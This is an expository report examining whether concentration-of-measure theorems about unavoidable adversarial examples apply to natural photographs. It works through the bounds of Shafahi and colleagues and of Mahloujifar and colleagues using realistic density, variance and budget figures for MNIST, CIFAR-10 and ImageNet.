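# Whether concentration-of-measure arguments about adversarial examples apply to natural images

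## The argument that adversarial examples are inevitable, and what it assumes about data

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and deliberately so that a classifier gets it wrong. Typically, an attacker takes a photograph that an image classifier labels correctly and adds a faint pattern of noise computed to change the label. A person sees no difference, but the classifier now mislabels the picture, often absurdly. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in deep neural networks in 2013. Researchers have proposed many defences since, but stronger attacks have broken most of them.

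By 2018 that record had led several groups to ask whether a defence was possible at all. They proved that for certain high-dimensional distributions it is impossible, or nearly so, because an attacker can make any realistic classifier fail on most inputs with small changes. The proofs use concentration of measure, a property of many high-dimensional distributions. Photographs are also high-dimensional, but the theorems are about spheres, cubes and Gaussian distributions, whereas the distribution of photographs is far less regular and nobody can write it down. Determining whether the theorems apply to photographs therefore requires measurement as well as proof.

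### Images, distances and budgets

To a classifier, a digital image is a list of n numbers, one per pixel for a grey picture and three per pixel for a colour one. With each number scaled to lie between 0 and 1, every image is a point in an n-dimensional cube. The attacker adds another list of n numbers to the image, and the budget, ε, is the largest change allowed.

Most work measures that change in one of two ways. L2 distance is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the n pixel values. L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an L∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale of an ordinary image file.

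The standard benchmarks are three collections of images. MNIST contains handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 contains tiny colour pictures of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, and ImageNet contains photographs in a thousand categories, which most classifiers take in at 224 × 224 pixels. The perturbation budgets below are conventions among researchers, not measured thresholds of human vision, and the L2 figure for MNIST is the least settled.

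| Benchmark | Image | Pixel values (n) | Usual L∞ budget | Usual L2 budget | L2 distance from all black to all white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 0.3 | 1.5 to 2 | 28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 8/255 | 0.5 | 55 |
| ImageNet | 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 4/255 | 3 | 388 |

Limiting the change to each pixel value allows different attacks from limiting the L2 distance. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.7, more than three times the usual L2 budget, so a theorem about one distance needs further work before it applies to the other.

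### From a few errors to errors nearly everywhere

Let μ be the distribution that inputs come from, so that μ(A) is the probability that a random input falls in the set A. The ε-expansion of A, written A_ε, is the set of all points within distance ε of A. The concentration function is then

h(μ, α, ε) = inf { μ(A_ε) : μ(A) ≥ α }.

The quantity h is the smallest probability that a set can have after it expands by ε, if it started with probability at least α. The argument then takes three steps.

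1. A classifier errs on some set of inputs, its error region, which has probability α. This α is the classifier's ordinary error rate, or risk.
2. Whatever shape the error region has, its ε-expansion has probability at least h(μ, α, ε).
3. Every point in that expansion lies within ε of an error, so an attacker with budget ε can push it into error.

Call the share of inputs that such an attacker can push into error the adversarial risk. Then

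adversarial risk ≥ h(μ, risk, ε).

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) proved this theorem, and *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) put it in the form used here. The inequality holds for every distribution and nearly restates the definition of h, so its strength depends on the size of h. Since a set is part of its own expansion, h is never less than α. If h is barely more than α, the theorem adds little to the fact that the classifier sometimes errs. Concentration of measure is the opposite case, in which h is close to 1 even for small ε.

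*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) gives a simple example of a distribution that behaves this way. The inputs are strings of n bits, all equally likely, and the distance between two strings is the number of bits in which they differ. When n = 10,000, a random string has about 5,000 ones, give or take 50 or so. Suppose a classifier errs on the 1% of strings with the most ones, roughly those with more than 5,116. No error region of that size is harder to reach. Half of all strings have at least 5,000 ones, and flipping 117 zeros in any of them produces a string in the error region. With 234 flips, an attacker can reach it from 99% of strings. In general, the two figures are about 1.17√n and 2.34√n, so the attacker needs to change a smaller share of the bits as strings get longer. For half of all strings, that share is 1.2% at n = 10,000 and under 0.4%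 at n = 100,000.

The theorem of Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody gives the same conclusion without requiring knowledge of which sets expand least. It requires only a bound on how much of the space a set of probability at least one half covers once expanded. Let α be the classifier's error rate, and suppose that expanding any such set by a budget b₁ makes it cover more than 1 − α of the space. Then expanding the error region by b₁ must cover more than half of the space. If it did not, the inputs left outside would have probability at least one half, so their own expansion would cover more than 1 − α and would have to meet the error region. Some input outside would then lie within b₁ of an error, which contradicts its being outside. Expanding by a further budget b₂ then covers nearly all of the space. The error rate is the only property of the classifier that the proof uses, so the result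 holds for any architecture, training method or defence.

Many textbook distributions concentrate strongly enough for this argument to apply, including the Gaussian and the uniform distributions on the sphere and the cube. Mahloujifar and colleagues show that when such an n-dimensional space is scaled to diameter 1, perturbations of order 1/√n are enough to raise a classifier's error rate from a constant to nearly 100%. The cube of images has a diagonal of √n, so in the original units an L2 perturbation that does not grow with n is enough. If images were uniformly distributed in the cube, the same perturbation size would work for both MNIST and ImageNet.

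Two papers reach similar conclusions for particular distributions. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) considers points on two concentric spheres in n dimensions. It proves that if a model misclassifies a small constant fraction of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest error is of order 1/√n. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that images come from a smooth generator fed with Gaussian noise, and shows that a small change can then alter any classifier's prediction on most of them.

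### Three definitions of an adversarial example

That last result concerns altered predictions, and the theorem of Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody concerns errors. The difference matters more than it looks. Write f for the classifier, c for the correct label, x for the original input and x′ for the changed one. Diochnos and colleagues sorted the definitions in use by what each one compares f(x′) with:

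- prediction change: f(x′) ≠ f(x), so the classifier's answer has moved;
- corrupted instance: f(x′) ≠ c(x), so the answer differs from the correct label of the original;
- error region: f(x′) ≠ c(x′), so the answer is wrong about the changed input itself.

The three coincide when the classifier is right about x and the change is too small to alter the correct label. For an accurate classifier under the usual budgets both conditions mostly hold, which is why experimental papers can afford to be casual about the choice. (In practice they score attacks against the label of the original image, the only label they have.)

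A classifier can be much more robust under the prediction-change definition than under the error-region one, as Diochnos and colleagues show with a simple task whose inputs are again random bit strings. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" only when ten particular bits are all ones, but the classifier has learned a stricter rule that requires those ten bits and ninety others to be ones. On a typical string, both rules give "no". Under the prediction-change definition, an attacker must change the classifier's answer, which means switching on every missing bit among the hundred, about fifty flips on average. Under the error-region definition, the attacker only has to make the classifier wrong. Switching on the missing bits among the ten, about five flips on average, is enough, because the correct answer becomes "yes" while the classifier's is still "no".

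The definitions differ most for a perfect classifier. If f agrees with c everywhere, the error region is empty and there is nothing to expand, so error-region theorems do not constrain f. Gilmer and colleagues trained such a classifier on their spheres. In 500 dimensions, with an unlimited supply of fresh training points, a small network with quadratic units learned an exact solution and had no adversarial examples. The same network trained on a million points made no mistakes on 20 million random test points but still had adversarial examples, so near-perfect accuracy is not enough to rule them out. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), who review this literature in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, describe the spheres result as covering even an optimal classifier, but the exact solution is a counterexample.

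Prediction-change theorems apply to a perfect classifier as much as to any other, because their proofs don't use the correct labels. Mahloujifar and colleagues prove one alongside their main result. They divide the labels into two groups so that the classifier uses neither group too rarely. In a concentrated space, nearly every input is then within a small distance of inputs assigned to each group, so a small perturbation can change its prediction. The result of Fawzi and colleagues is also a prediction-change theorem, as is the bound for images in a cube in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018). A perfect classifier can also fail under the corrupted-instance definition, which amounts to prediction change when f equals c.

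A perfect classifier's predictions are the correct labels, so for such a classifier a prediction-change theorem implies that almost every picture of a dog is a tiny change away from a picture that truly shows something else. People would presumably have noticed such pairs of pictures. Fawzi and colleagues accept the implication and conclude that either small changes of this sort also fool humans, or natural images do not come from a smooth generator with many independent inputs. In the second case, the theorem is still true, but it is evidence that photographs are not the kind of data it describes.

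### What the argument needs from the data

Four assumptions carry the weight, and photographs could fail any of them.

The most important assumption is that probability is spread widely over the space, without gaps. This would fail if, for example, the data formed ten classes of equal size, each a tight clump, with wide empty stretches between them. An error region inside one clump could expand to fill it, but with a modest budget it could not reach the next, so h would stay at or below 0.1 and at least nine tenths of the inputs would be safe. None of the 2018 proofs rules this out for photographs. Diochnos and colleagues state that their bounds do not cover the distributions that generate images or voices, and Mahloujifar and colleagues leave the question of whether images form a concentrated space to future work.

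This literature uses the word "concentrated" in two nearly opposite senses. In the sense used so far, a distribution is concentrated when every set of non-negligible probability expands to cover almost everything, as with the uniform distribution on a high-dimensional cube. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) instead call a distribution concentrated when nearly all its probability sits in a region whose volume is exponentially small in n. By that definition, the uniform distribution is not concentrated. A reader may therefore find one paper stating that concentrated data make adversarial examples inevitable, and Shafahi and colleagues stating that they are guaranteed "provided the class distribution is not overly concentrated", and both statements are correct. To avoid this confusion, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call the small-volume property "localized",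 and this report uses that term from here on.

A distribution can occupy a tiny volume and still show concentration of measure, so the two senses are only nearly opposite. Each of Gilmer's spheres is a surface with zero volume in the surrounding space, yet measure concentrates on it and the error-region theorem holds. Showing that images occupy a tiny volume is therefore not enough to rule out the argument for them. Whether it applies also depends on how probability is distributed within that volume and how far apart the classes are.

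The argument also needs a non-negligible error rate, though how much this matters depends on the distribution. It hardly matters on Gilmer's spheres, where the bound on the average distance to the nearest error is proportional to a quantity that is 2.33 at 99% accuracy and 4.75 at 99.9999%. Making errors ten thousand times rarer therefore only roughly doubles the bound. On a distribution that concentrates weakly, h may stay close to α, in which case a low error rate protects a classifier well.

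The error-region theorems also assume that a correct label, c, exists at every point the attacker might reach. The points near a photograph include blended, smeared and noisy images that no camera produced and no one has labelled. Some real inputs have no clear label either, such as a badly written 5 that might be a 6. Pal and colleagues give this example and object that the error-region analysis requires a deterministic label where the data support only a probable one. If "I don't know" is sometimes the right response, the error region's boundary and probability are matters of convention.

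The remaining assumption is that the distance between two images matches how different they look to people. The theorems bound how far an attacker must move an image, and the conclusion is alarming only if people wouldn't notice such a small change. L2 and L∞ distance only roughly measure what people notice. A detailed photograph shifted sideways by one pixel looks the same, but its L2 distance from the original can be many times any budget in the table. An L2 budget of 0.5 is also enough to turn one mid-grey pixel of a CIFAR-10 image dull red, which is easy to see against a plain grey background.

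## The 2018 theorem for images in a cube, with real numbers put in

Of the 2018 results, the main theorem of *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* comes closest to describing real image files. The theorem applies when each class of images has a distribution over the cube with bounded density. The only property of that distribution in the formula is a number called U, so anyone who can bound U for a class of photographs can check whether the theorem guarantees anything about them.

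### The theorem and its proof

Take one class, say dogs, and a classifier that gives the label "dog" to at most half of the cube by volume. (At most one class can take up more than half, so with ten classes at least nine qualify.) Pick a dog picture at random. Shafahi and colleagues prove that, with probability at least

1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε),

either the classifier already gets the picture wrong or the picture has an adversarial example within L2 distance ε.

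U, the density ceiling of the class, is the highest value that the class's probability density reaches, on a scale where the uniform distribution over the cube has density 1 everywhere. U is at least 1, and it equals 1 only if the class is uniform. If all the pictures in a class fit into a region of volume V, their density averages 1/V there, so U is at least 1/V.

The proof starts from the part of the cube that the classifier does not label "dog", which has volume at least one half, and shows that nearly everything else lies within ε of it. It uses a result known since the 1970s, that the sets that expand least under the Gaussian distribution are half-spaces (everything on one side of a flat boundary). Applying the normal cumulative distribution function to each coordinate turns a Gaussian point into a uniform point in the cube and shrinks every distance by a factor of at least √(2π), or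 about 2.5. A step of ε in the cube therefore reaches at least as much as a step of 2.5ε in the Gaussian space, so the expanded "not dog" region misses at most a fraction exp(−πε²)/(2πε) of the cube.

Any dog picture that the classifier gets right, and whose classification no attack within the budget can change, must lie in that leftover fraction. The density of the class never exceeds U, so the probability that a dog picture lies there is at most U times the fraction's volume. Subtracting this bound from 1 gives the theorem. The bound assumes the worst case, in which the class has density U throughout the leftover fraction.

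The published statement has exp(−2πε²) where the formula above has exp(−πε²). Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues corrected it in 2026 by going back to the proof. The error is in the last line of an appendix, which quotes a standard estimate for the tail of the normal distribution but omits a factor of ½ in the exponent. It was introduced during revision, since the 2018 web page announcing *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* and the manuscript submitted to a 2019 conference both have the right exponent, though they lack the ε in the denominator.

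The formula with the doubled exponent is false as well as unproved. Suppose a class is uniform over the cube and a classifier assigns an image to it if the average pixel value is above one half. When n is large, the safe fraction of the cube shrinks roughly as exp(−6ε²), which is slower than exp(−2πε²) because 2π is about 6.28. At ε = 2, the safe fraction is about twice the published upper limit.

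### How small U would have to be

At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of ε = 0.5, exp(−πε²) is 0.456 and 2πε is 3.14, so the guaranteed probability is 1 − 0.145U. Once U exceeds about 6.9, that number is negative and the bound is vacuous, meaning that it is true but guarantees nothing. This happens if three pixel values use only half their range across a class, for instance if three values near the top edge are never below 0.5. The pictures then fit into an eighth of the cube, which makes U at least 8, even if the other 3,069 values are random noise.

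Shafahi and colleagues illustrate their theorem with a larger budget, ε = 10, at which an attack makes ResNet-50, a standard image network, label a photograph of a cat as a traffic light. Over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture, this is a typical change of 6.6 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. The bound now remains informative until U reaches about 10¹³⁸. Slight restrictions on each pixel value are enough to exceed that limit, because they multiply. A class that uses a share r of the range of every pixel value has volume at most rⁿ, so its U is at least 1/rⁿ. With n = 150,528, this passes 10¹³⁸ once r falls to about 99.8%. A class whose pictures never used the brightest of the 256 levels would therefore exceed the limit.

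The table applies the same arithmetic to the usual L2 budgets. Each of the last two columns gives a condition on a class that would by itself make the bound vacuous.

| Images | ε | Bound is vacuous once U exceeds | Pixel values restricted to half their range | Or share of the range used by every pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 6.9 | 3 of 3,072 | 99.94% |
| MNIST | 1.5 | 11,000 | 14 of 784 | 98.8% |
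| ImageNet | 3 | 3.6 × 10¹³ | 46 of 150,528 | 99.98% |
| ImageNet | 10 | 10¹³⁸ | 460 of 150,528 | 99.8% |

Real classes are far more restricted than this. Many pixels near the border of an MNIST image are black in all or very nearly all pictures of a given digit. In photographs, the main restriction is that neighbouring pixels resemble each other. If two pixel values always agree to within a tenth of the range, they use only 19% of their joint range, so three such pairs confine a class to 0.7% of the cube. Even if all three pairs agreed in only half of the pictures, U would be at least 73.

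File compression gives a simpler check that needs no assumption about which pixels resemble each other. An ordinary image file stores each pixel value as one of 256 levels, so one can treat each possible image as a small cell of the cube. Because there are far fewer short files than long ones, the images that a given lossless format can shorten by at least s bits make up less than 2^(1−s) of all possible images. If the format saves at least four bits on every picture in a class, U is above 8, and the bound at ε = 0.5 is vacuous. At ε = 10, a saving of 461 bits, or 58 bytes out of 150,528, is enough to make the bound vacuous. PNG, a common lossless format, typically saves tens of thousands of bytes on a photograph of that size. Only almost incompressible pictures, which look like static, could keep U low enough for the bound to be informative.

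The phrase "in high dimensions" can make the theorem look stronger than this. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues rewrite the bound in terms of the mean squared change per pixel value, γ = ε²/n, which turns the exponential into exp(−πγn). If γ and U stay fixed while n grows, the guaranteed probability tends to 1, and adversarial examples become inevitable. But U changes as photographs gain pixels. With γ fixed at its value for the ImageNet budget of ε = 3, each additional pixel value shrinks the exponential by about 0.02%. If the new value is predictable from its neighbours to within a tenth of the range in either direction, it also multiplies U by at least five, so U grows much faster than the exponential shrinks.

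A sharper proof would help only to a limited extent. The formula uses an approximation to the normal tail, and using the exact tail raises the threshold for U at ε = 0.5 from 6.9 to 9.5. Confining four pixel values to half their range is still enough to exceed it. The classifier that goes by average pixel value limits any further gain. At ε = 0.5 it leaves about 4% of the cube safe when n is large, so any bound that multiplies U by the safe volume gives no guarantee once U exceeds 24, which takes five half-range pixel values. For ImageNet at ε = 3, the same reasoning raises the number of half-range pixel values needed from 46 to at most 83.

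Shafahi and colleagues also give a stronger bound for a classifier that assigns "dog" only a small part of the cube, though it helps less than it seems. If that part is a thousandth of the cube, the threshold at ε = 0.5 rises to about 140,000. But if the classifier labels most dog pictures correctly, most of the class lies inside that thousandth, so U is already in the hundreds or higher. Eighteen pixel values confined to half their range are then enough to make the bound vacuous.

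A weaker guarantee does not help much either. A companion theorem guarantees only that at least one picture in the class has an adversarial example, provided that the class occupies a volume of at least ½ exp(−πε²). At ε = 0.5 that volume is 23% of the cube. A class in which three pixel values are each confined to half their range occupies at most 12.5%, so the theorem does not apply to it. Shafahi and colleagues observe that with ε = √n the condition is mild, since a class need only contain a small cube with sides of about 0.043. But √n is the distance from an all-black image to an all-white one, and they acknowledge that a guarantee at that distance does not establish anything about small changes.

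This theorem leaves open whether robust classifiers exist for photographs. An enormous U does not imply that they do, because a class with an enormous U can still lie right next to another class. Pal and colleagues likewise observe that the 2018 bounds need a fairly flat density, and that one can construct distributions with unbounded density for which robust classifiers exist.

### Thickening the data with noise

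A more basic objection is that photographs may not have a density. If the pictures in a class form a surface with fewer dimensions than the cube, as researchers commonly suppose, the class fills zero volume and U is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues reply that one can add a random amount between −ε₁ and ε₁ to each pixel value, and then look for adversarial examples within a distance ε₂ of the noisy pictures. The noisy pictures fill a positive volume. They note that several attack and training methods already take a small random step before searching for an adversarial example.

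Thickening makes U finite, but the bound guarantees something only if U is also small, and U is too large even in a very favourable case. Suppose the pixel values of a CIFAR-sized picture are all independent and uniform, except for one that is always mid-grey. Noise of up to 8/255 spreads that one value over 16/255 of its range, so U is 255/16, or about 15.9. At ε₂ = 0.5, U must be below 6.9, so a single missing dimension is enough to make the bound vacuous.

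Each further missing dimension multiplies U by 15.9. At ε₂ = 10 with 150,528 pixel values, the bound tolerates 114 missing dimensions but not 115, so the data would have to vary freely in at least 150,414 directions, and image datasets appear to vary in far fewer.

Stronger noise lowers U, but it soon destroys the picture. If half of the 3,072 dimensions were missing, bringing U below 6.9 would take noise of about ±0.499 on every pixel value, enough to turn any picture into static. A guarantee about the thickened data would also apply to noisy pictures rather than the original photographs, so the noise counts towards the total change from the original. At ±8/255, noise alone moves a CIFAR-10 image by a typical L2 distance of 1.0, which is twice the usual attack budget.

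Adding cropped, rotated and filtered copies of photographs is a more natural way to thicken a class than adding noise, but it gives the same result. When Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated class volumes this way, the bound was below zero.

### Letting the classifier decline to answer

The theorem assumes that a classifier labels every point in the cube, including those that look like static. Shafahi and colleagues also consider a classifier that can output "don't know". It could assign its ten or a thousand class labels only to small regions around plausible images and reject everything else. The regions for different classes might then be too far apart for an attacker to move an image from one to another.

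They add that an attacker could still push pictures into the "don't know" region. The theorem covers this case as it stands, because its proof treats "don't know" as one more label. It bounds the attacker's ability to take away the right answer, whether the replacement is a wrong answer or a refusal. So even on data with a low U, the theorem would not show that an attacker can make such a classifier give a wrong label. Refusal is a much milder failure if the system can pass the rejected image to a person, but it may not be for a car that has to act within a fraction of a second.

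### Why the L∞ version is weak

Most experiments use an L∞ budget. The theorem holds for L∞ distance with the same formula, because the largest single change is never more than the Euclidean length of all the changes together. But L∞ budgets are small. The usual one for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or 0.031, on a scale where a change of 1 can turn any image into any other. At that value the formula gives 1 − 5.06U. Even for perfectly uniform data, where U is 1, this lower bound on the probability is about −4, so it guarantees nothing.

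Part of the problem is that the tail approximation is poor for small ε. With the exact normal tail and U = 1, the guarantee becomes 53%. If a class is distributed uniformly over the cube and the classifier assigns half the cube to it, 50% of its members are already misclassified without an attacker, so the guarantee is only 3 percentage points higher.

Shafahi and colleagues say this weakness is real and not a failure of their method, because some sets expand almost as little as the formula allows. A simple example is a classifier that labels an image by whether one pixel value is above one half. With an L∞ budget of 8/255, an attacker can change the label only if that value is within 0.031 of the boundary. For any number of pixels, the region on one side expands from 50% of the cube to 53.14%, while the guaranteed minimum is 53.13%.

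Now suppose the classifier uses the average of all the pixel values. In uniform random images of CIFAR-10 size, that average has a standard deviation of only about 0.005, so shifting every value by 8/255 moves it by six standard deviations and changes the answer for nearly every image. The one-pixel rule also divides the cube in half, but it is almost immune to L∞ attacks. A theorem about every classifier has to cover that rule too, even though it would be useless for recognising objects, so we can't use the theorem to guarantee much about L∞ attacks in the cube.

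Another version covers attacks that change only a few pixel values, but by any amount. If the attacker may alter k of the n values, the guaranteed probability is 1 − 2U·exp(−k²/n). For a CIFAR-10 image, this is vacuous at every possible U unless k is at least 47. With 5,000 of 150,528 values altered, as in another of the cat examples, the bound is vacuous for a class that uses only half the range in 239 of the values.

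### Enlarged digits and the effect of resolution

Classifiers for ImageNet photographs are easier to fool than classifiers for MNIST digits, and many researchers had concluded from this that high dimension itself makes classifiers easier to fool. Shafahi and colleagues tested this idea by enlarging MNIST images without adding any content. They replaced every pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels, so that b = 2 gives a 56 × 56 image and b = 4 gives 112 × 112.

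They then proved that enlarging the digits changes the fundamental limit only by rescaling the distance. Suppose that every classifier for the original digits has adversarial examples within L2 distance ε for at least a share p of the images in some class. Then every classifier for the enlarged digits has them within bε for at least the same share of that class, and the converse also holds.

The proof turns any classifier for large images into one for small images by enlarging each input first. A change of length ε to the small image becomes a change of length bε to the large one, because each altered value now appears b² times and length is the square root of a sum of squares. By assumption, the small classifier can be fooled, so the large one can be too. Conversely, the proof turns a classifier for small images into one for large images by first averaging each block down to a single pixel,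 which shrinks the length of any change by a factor of at least b. The distance from black to white also grows by a factor of b, so the attacker needs the same share of it at every resolution.

In the experiments, networks with ordinary training did not follow this rule and became much easier to fool as the images grew. This vulnerability was avoidable, because putting a block-averaging step in front of a robust classifier for small digits gives an equally robust classifier for large digits.

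Adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images, gave different results. The curve showing how often attacks succeed at each budget was twice as wide for 56 × 56 images as for 28 × 28, and its width doubled again at 112 × 112. The networks also went abruptly from robust to vulnerable as the budget passed a critical value, as the formula would predict. Shafahi and colleagues think it reasonable to suspect that these networks were near the fundamental limit.

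That inference is weak. Networks that reached only a third of the limit at every resolution would produce curves that double in the same way. The doubling shows that adversarial training worked no worse as the images grew, but not how much better another classifier could do. The cube theorem can't locate the limit here either. The pixels within a block are exactly equal, so for any b above 1 the enlarged digits fill zero volume and U is infinite, whereas Shafahi and colleagues describe U as growing with b just fast enough to cancel the shrinking exponential. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider the test inconclusive, mainly because the images are so simple. Copied pixels also lack the fine detail that a real photograph gains at higher resolution.

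### Complexity in place of dimension

Shafahi and colleagues compared 56 × 56 digits, which have 3,136 pixel values, with CIFAR-10 pictures, which have 3,072. Both datasets have ten classes. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training, which suggests that something other than dimension makes photographs harder to defend than digits.

"Are adversarial examples inevitable?" attributes the gap to image complexity. Neighbouring pixels are less strongly correlated in CIFAR-10 than in enlarged digits, and pictures within a class vary in more ways. The classes are therefore more spread out and should have a lower U, which by the theorem lowers the limit on robustness. On this view, complexity matters more than the number of pixels, and that limit may itself be lower for CIFAR-10.

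The comparison is good evidence that pixel count alone does not explain the gap, but much weaker evidence that U does, because nobody measured U for either dataset. Digits are bright strokes on a black background, whereas CIFAR-10 classes differ in subtler ways, and classifiers make more mistakes on CIFAR-10 before any attack. Either difference could widen the gap. The web summary suggests that complex classes may have "much lower values" of U and so a meaningful bound, but at the usual CIFAR-10 budget U would have to be below 6.9 for the bound to be meaningful.

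Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the question in their title is ill-posed. They argue that every classification problem has some limit on robustness, which depends on the data, the strength of the attacker and how one measures a change. They accept that nobody can know the exact distribution of real images or the limits that follow from it, but suggest that for complex images in high dimensions the limits "may be far worse than our intuition tells us". For photographs, that suggestion rests on the CIFAR-10 experiment, because at realistic values of U the theorem is consistent with any limit.

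## Measured concentration at the error rates classifiers have

The cube theorem fails to constrain photographs because their U is enormous. Under the error-region inequality, which doesn't involve U, a classifier with error rate α has adversarial risk of at least h(μ, α, ε), where h is the concentration function. The strength of this bound depends on how large h is at real error rates and the usual budgets.

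### What the formula for Gaussian data gives

For Gaussian data and L2 distance, h has an exact formula. The half-space that expands least is the one whose boundary cuts across the direction in which the data vary most. If s is the standard deviation in that direction, then

h(μ, α, ε) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/s),

where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function. The boundary starts Φ⁻¹(α) standard deviations from the mean, and the attacker's budget shifts it by ε/s more. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, derive this from the classical result for round Gaussians and extend the inequality to other distances, including L∞.

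Suppose first that the pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image were independent, each with a standard deviation of 0.25, roughly the actual value for that dataset. Then s is 0.25 in every direction, and the usual perturbation budget of 0.5 equals two standard deviations. An error region of 1% grows to 37%, and one of 5% grows to 64%, so no classifier with a 5% error rate could have a robust accuracy above 36%.

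Pixel values in real photographs are correlated, because some photographs are bright all over and others dark. A budget of 0.5 spread evenly over 3,072 values changes each by only 2.3 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, far less than the usual difference in brightness between two photographs. If the standard deviation s is about 7 in the brightness direction, the budget is a fourteenth of a standard deviation, and a 1% error region grows to 1.2%.

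Published figures suggest that 7 is a reasonable value for s. *A Tour of Visualization Techniques for Computer Vision Datasets* (2022) analyses a collection of cropped object photographs in which the direction of greatest variance separates dark pictures from bright ones and carries about 24% of the variance. The same share at CIFAR-10's size would make s about 6.8. For CIFAR-10 itself, *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reports that the 16 leading directions together carry about 72% of the variance. The first must carry at least a sixteenth of that, so s is at least 2.9. Even at 2.9, a 1% region grows to at most 1.6%.

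When s is 7, a single direction carries a quarter of the variance. Relative to its overall spread, the Gaussian then concentrates only as strongly as a round one in four dimensions, even though it has 3,072 pixel values. If the leading direction keeps its share of the variance, higher resolution doesn't change this, because s grows with √n. For 224 × 224 pictures with a 24% share and the same pixel spread, s is about 47, and a budget of 3 again raises 1% to only 1.2%. If pixels were independent, s would stay at 0.25 and the same budget would cover nearly everything.

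### What searches of real datasets found

Photographs are not Gaussian, so the formula needs checking against data. Mahloujifar and colleagues developed the first general method for doing this in 2019. It searches a family of simple regions for one that contains a share α of the images and, when expanded, takes in as few others as possible. It then scores that region on images the search did not use. For L∞ the regions were everything outside boxes drawn around dense clusters of images, and for L2 they were unions of balls. Prescott and colleagues replaced the boxes with half-spaces, trying directions derived from those of greatest variance. On artificial Gaussian data with 784 dimensions, half-spaces gave 26.4% and boxes gave 89.8%, against a true value of 26.0%.

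Each result below gives the fraction of held-out images that fall inside the best region, before and after expansion. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset | Distance and budget | Target α | Mahloujifar and colleagues | Prescott and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L∞, 0.3 | 1% | 1.15% → 7.24% | 1.25% → 1.75% |
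| MNIST | L2, 1.58 | 1% | 1.07% → 2.19% | – |
| Fashion-MNIST | L∞, 0.3 | 5% | 6.13% → 17.46% | 5.24% → 8.01% |
| SVHN | L∞, 0.01 | 5% | 8.83% → 10.17% | 5.23% → 5.56% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 5% | 5.94% → 18.13% | 5.22% → 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 16/255 | 5% | 5.28% → 28.83% | 5.19% → 7.34% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.49 | 5% | 5.14% → 5.83% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.98 | 5% | 5.12% → 6.56% | – |

The value of h is never below α, and the searches show that it can't be much above α. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, h lies between about 5% and 6.3%.

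The Gaussian formula is a good guide for L2. Mahloujifar and colleagues also tested a half-space on CIFAR-10, which they found with the method Gilmer and colleagues used on MNIST. Expanding it by an L2 distance of 0.49 raised the share of images it contained from 5.27% to 5.93%. The formula predicts 6.1% with s = 7, and would predict 63% if pixels were independent.

The L∞ results are weaker evidence than the L2 results that photographs differ from the distributions in the theorems. Prescott and colleagues show that when pixels are independent and Gaussian, the half-space that expands least in L∞ distance depends on a single pixel. With a standard deviation of 0.25, such a region grows from 5% to only 6.4% at a budget of 8/255. Pure noise would therefore have produced nearly the same figure as the CIFAR-10 photographs did. The cube theorem has the same weakness, as the one-pixel rule illustrates,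 and it has little to do with natural images.

### What a slowly expanding region proves

Since h is a minimum over all regions, one slowly expanding region is enough to show that h is small and intrinsic robustness is high. Intrinsic robustness is 1 − h, the highest robust accuracy that any classifier with an error rate of at least α could reach. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the half-space shows that concentration does not rule out a classifier that errs on about 5% of images and still has a robust accuracy of 93.7%.

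Prescott and colleagues define that classifier as giving the correct label everywhere outside the half-space and a wrong one everywhere inside, and they note that it may not be learnable. With a brightness half-space, it would mislabel the brightest 5% of photographs and get all the others right. An attacker could fool it only on pictures that were already almost bright enough to fall in the half-space. Ordinary networks, by contrast, confuse cats with dogs at every level of brightness.

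A related objection comes from Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*. The concentration function takes no account of labels, so shuffling all the labels in CIFAR-10 at random would leave h unchanged while making the task hopeless. They illustrate the problem with two classes that form two round Gaussian clumps. The region that expands least is a half-space on the far side of one clump, away from the other class. Every point in and around it has the same label, so even a crude method such as copying the label of the nearest training example would get it right. A trained classifier is more likely to err between the clumps. (By restricting the search to regions where people are unsure of the label, Zhang and Evans obtain much lower limits on robustness for CIFAR-10.)

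The variance of CIFAR-10 suggests why real error regions expand faster than the best half-space. According to *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, only about 2% of the variance lies outside the 512 leading directions, but the other 2,560 directions are still useful for classification. Their typical standard deviation is about 0.04, so an L2 perturbation of 0.5 spans about 13 standard deviations. The same perturbation spans the fewest standard deviations in the 16 leading directions. Networks can fit the training set with those 16, but those directions are not much use for recognising new images. Training only for accuracy therefore favours features that an attacker can easily overwrite.

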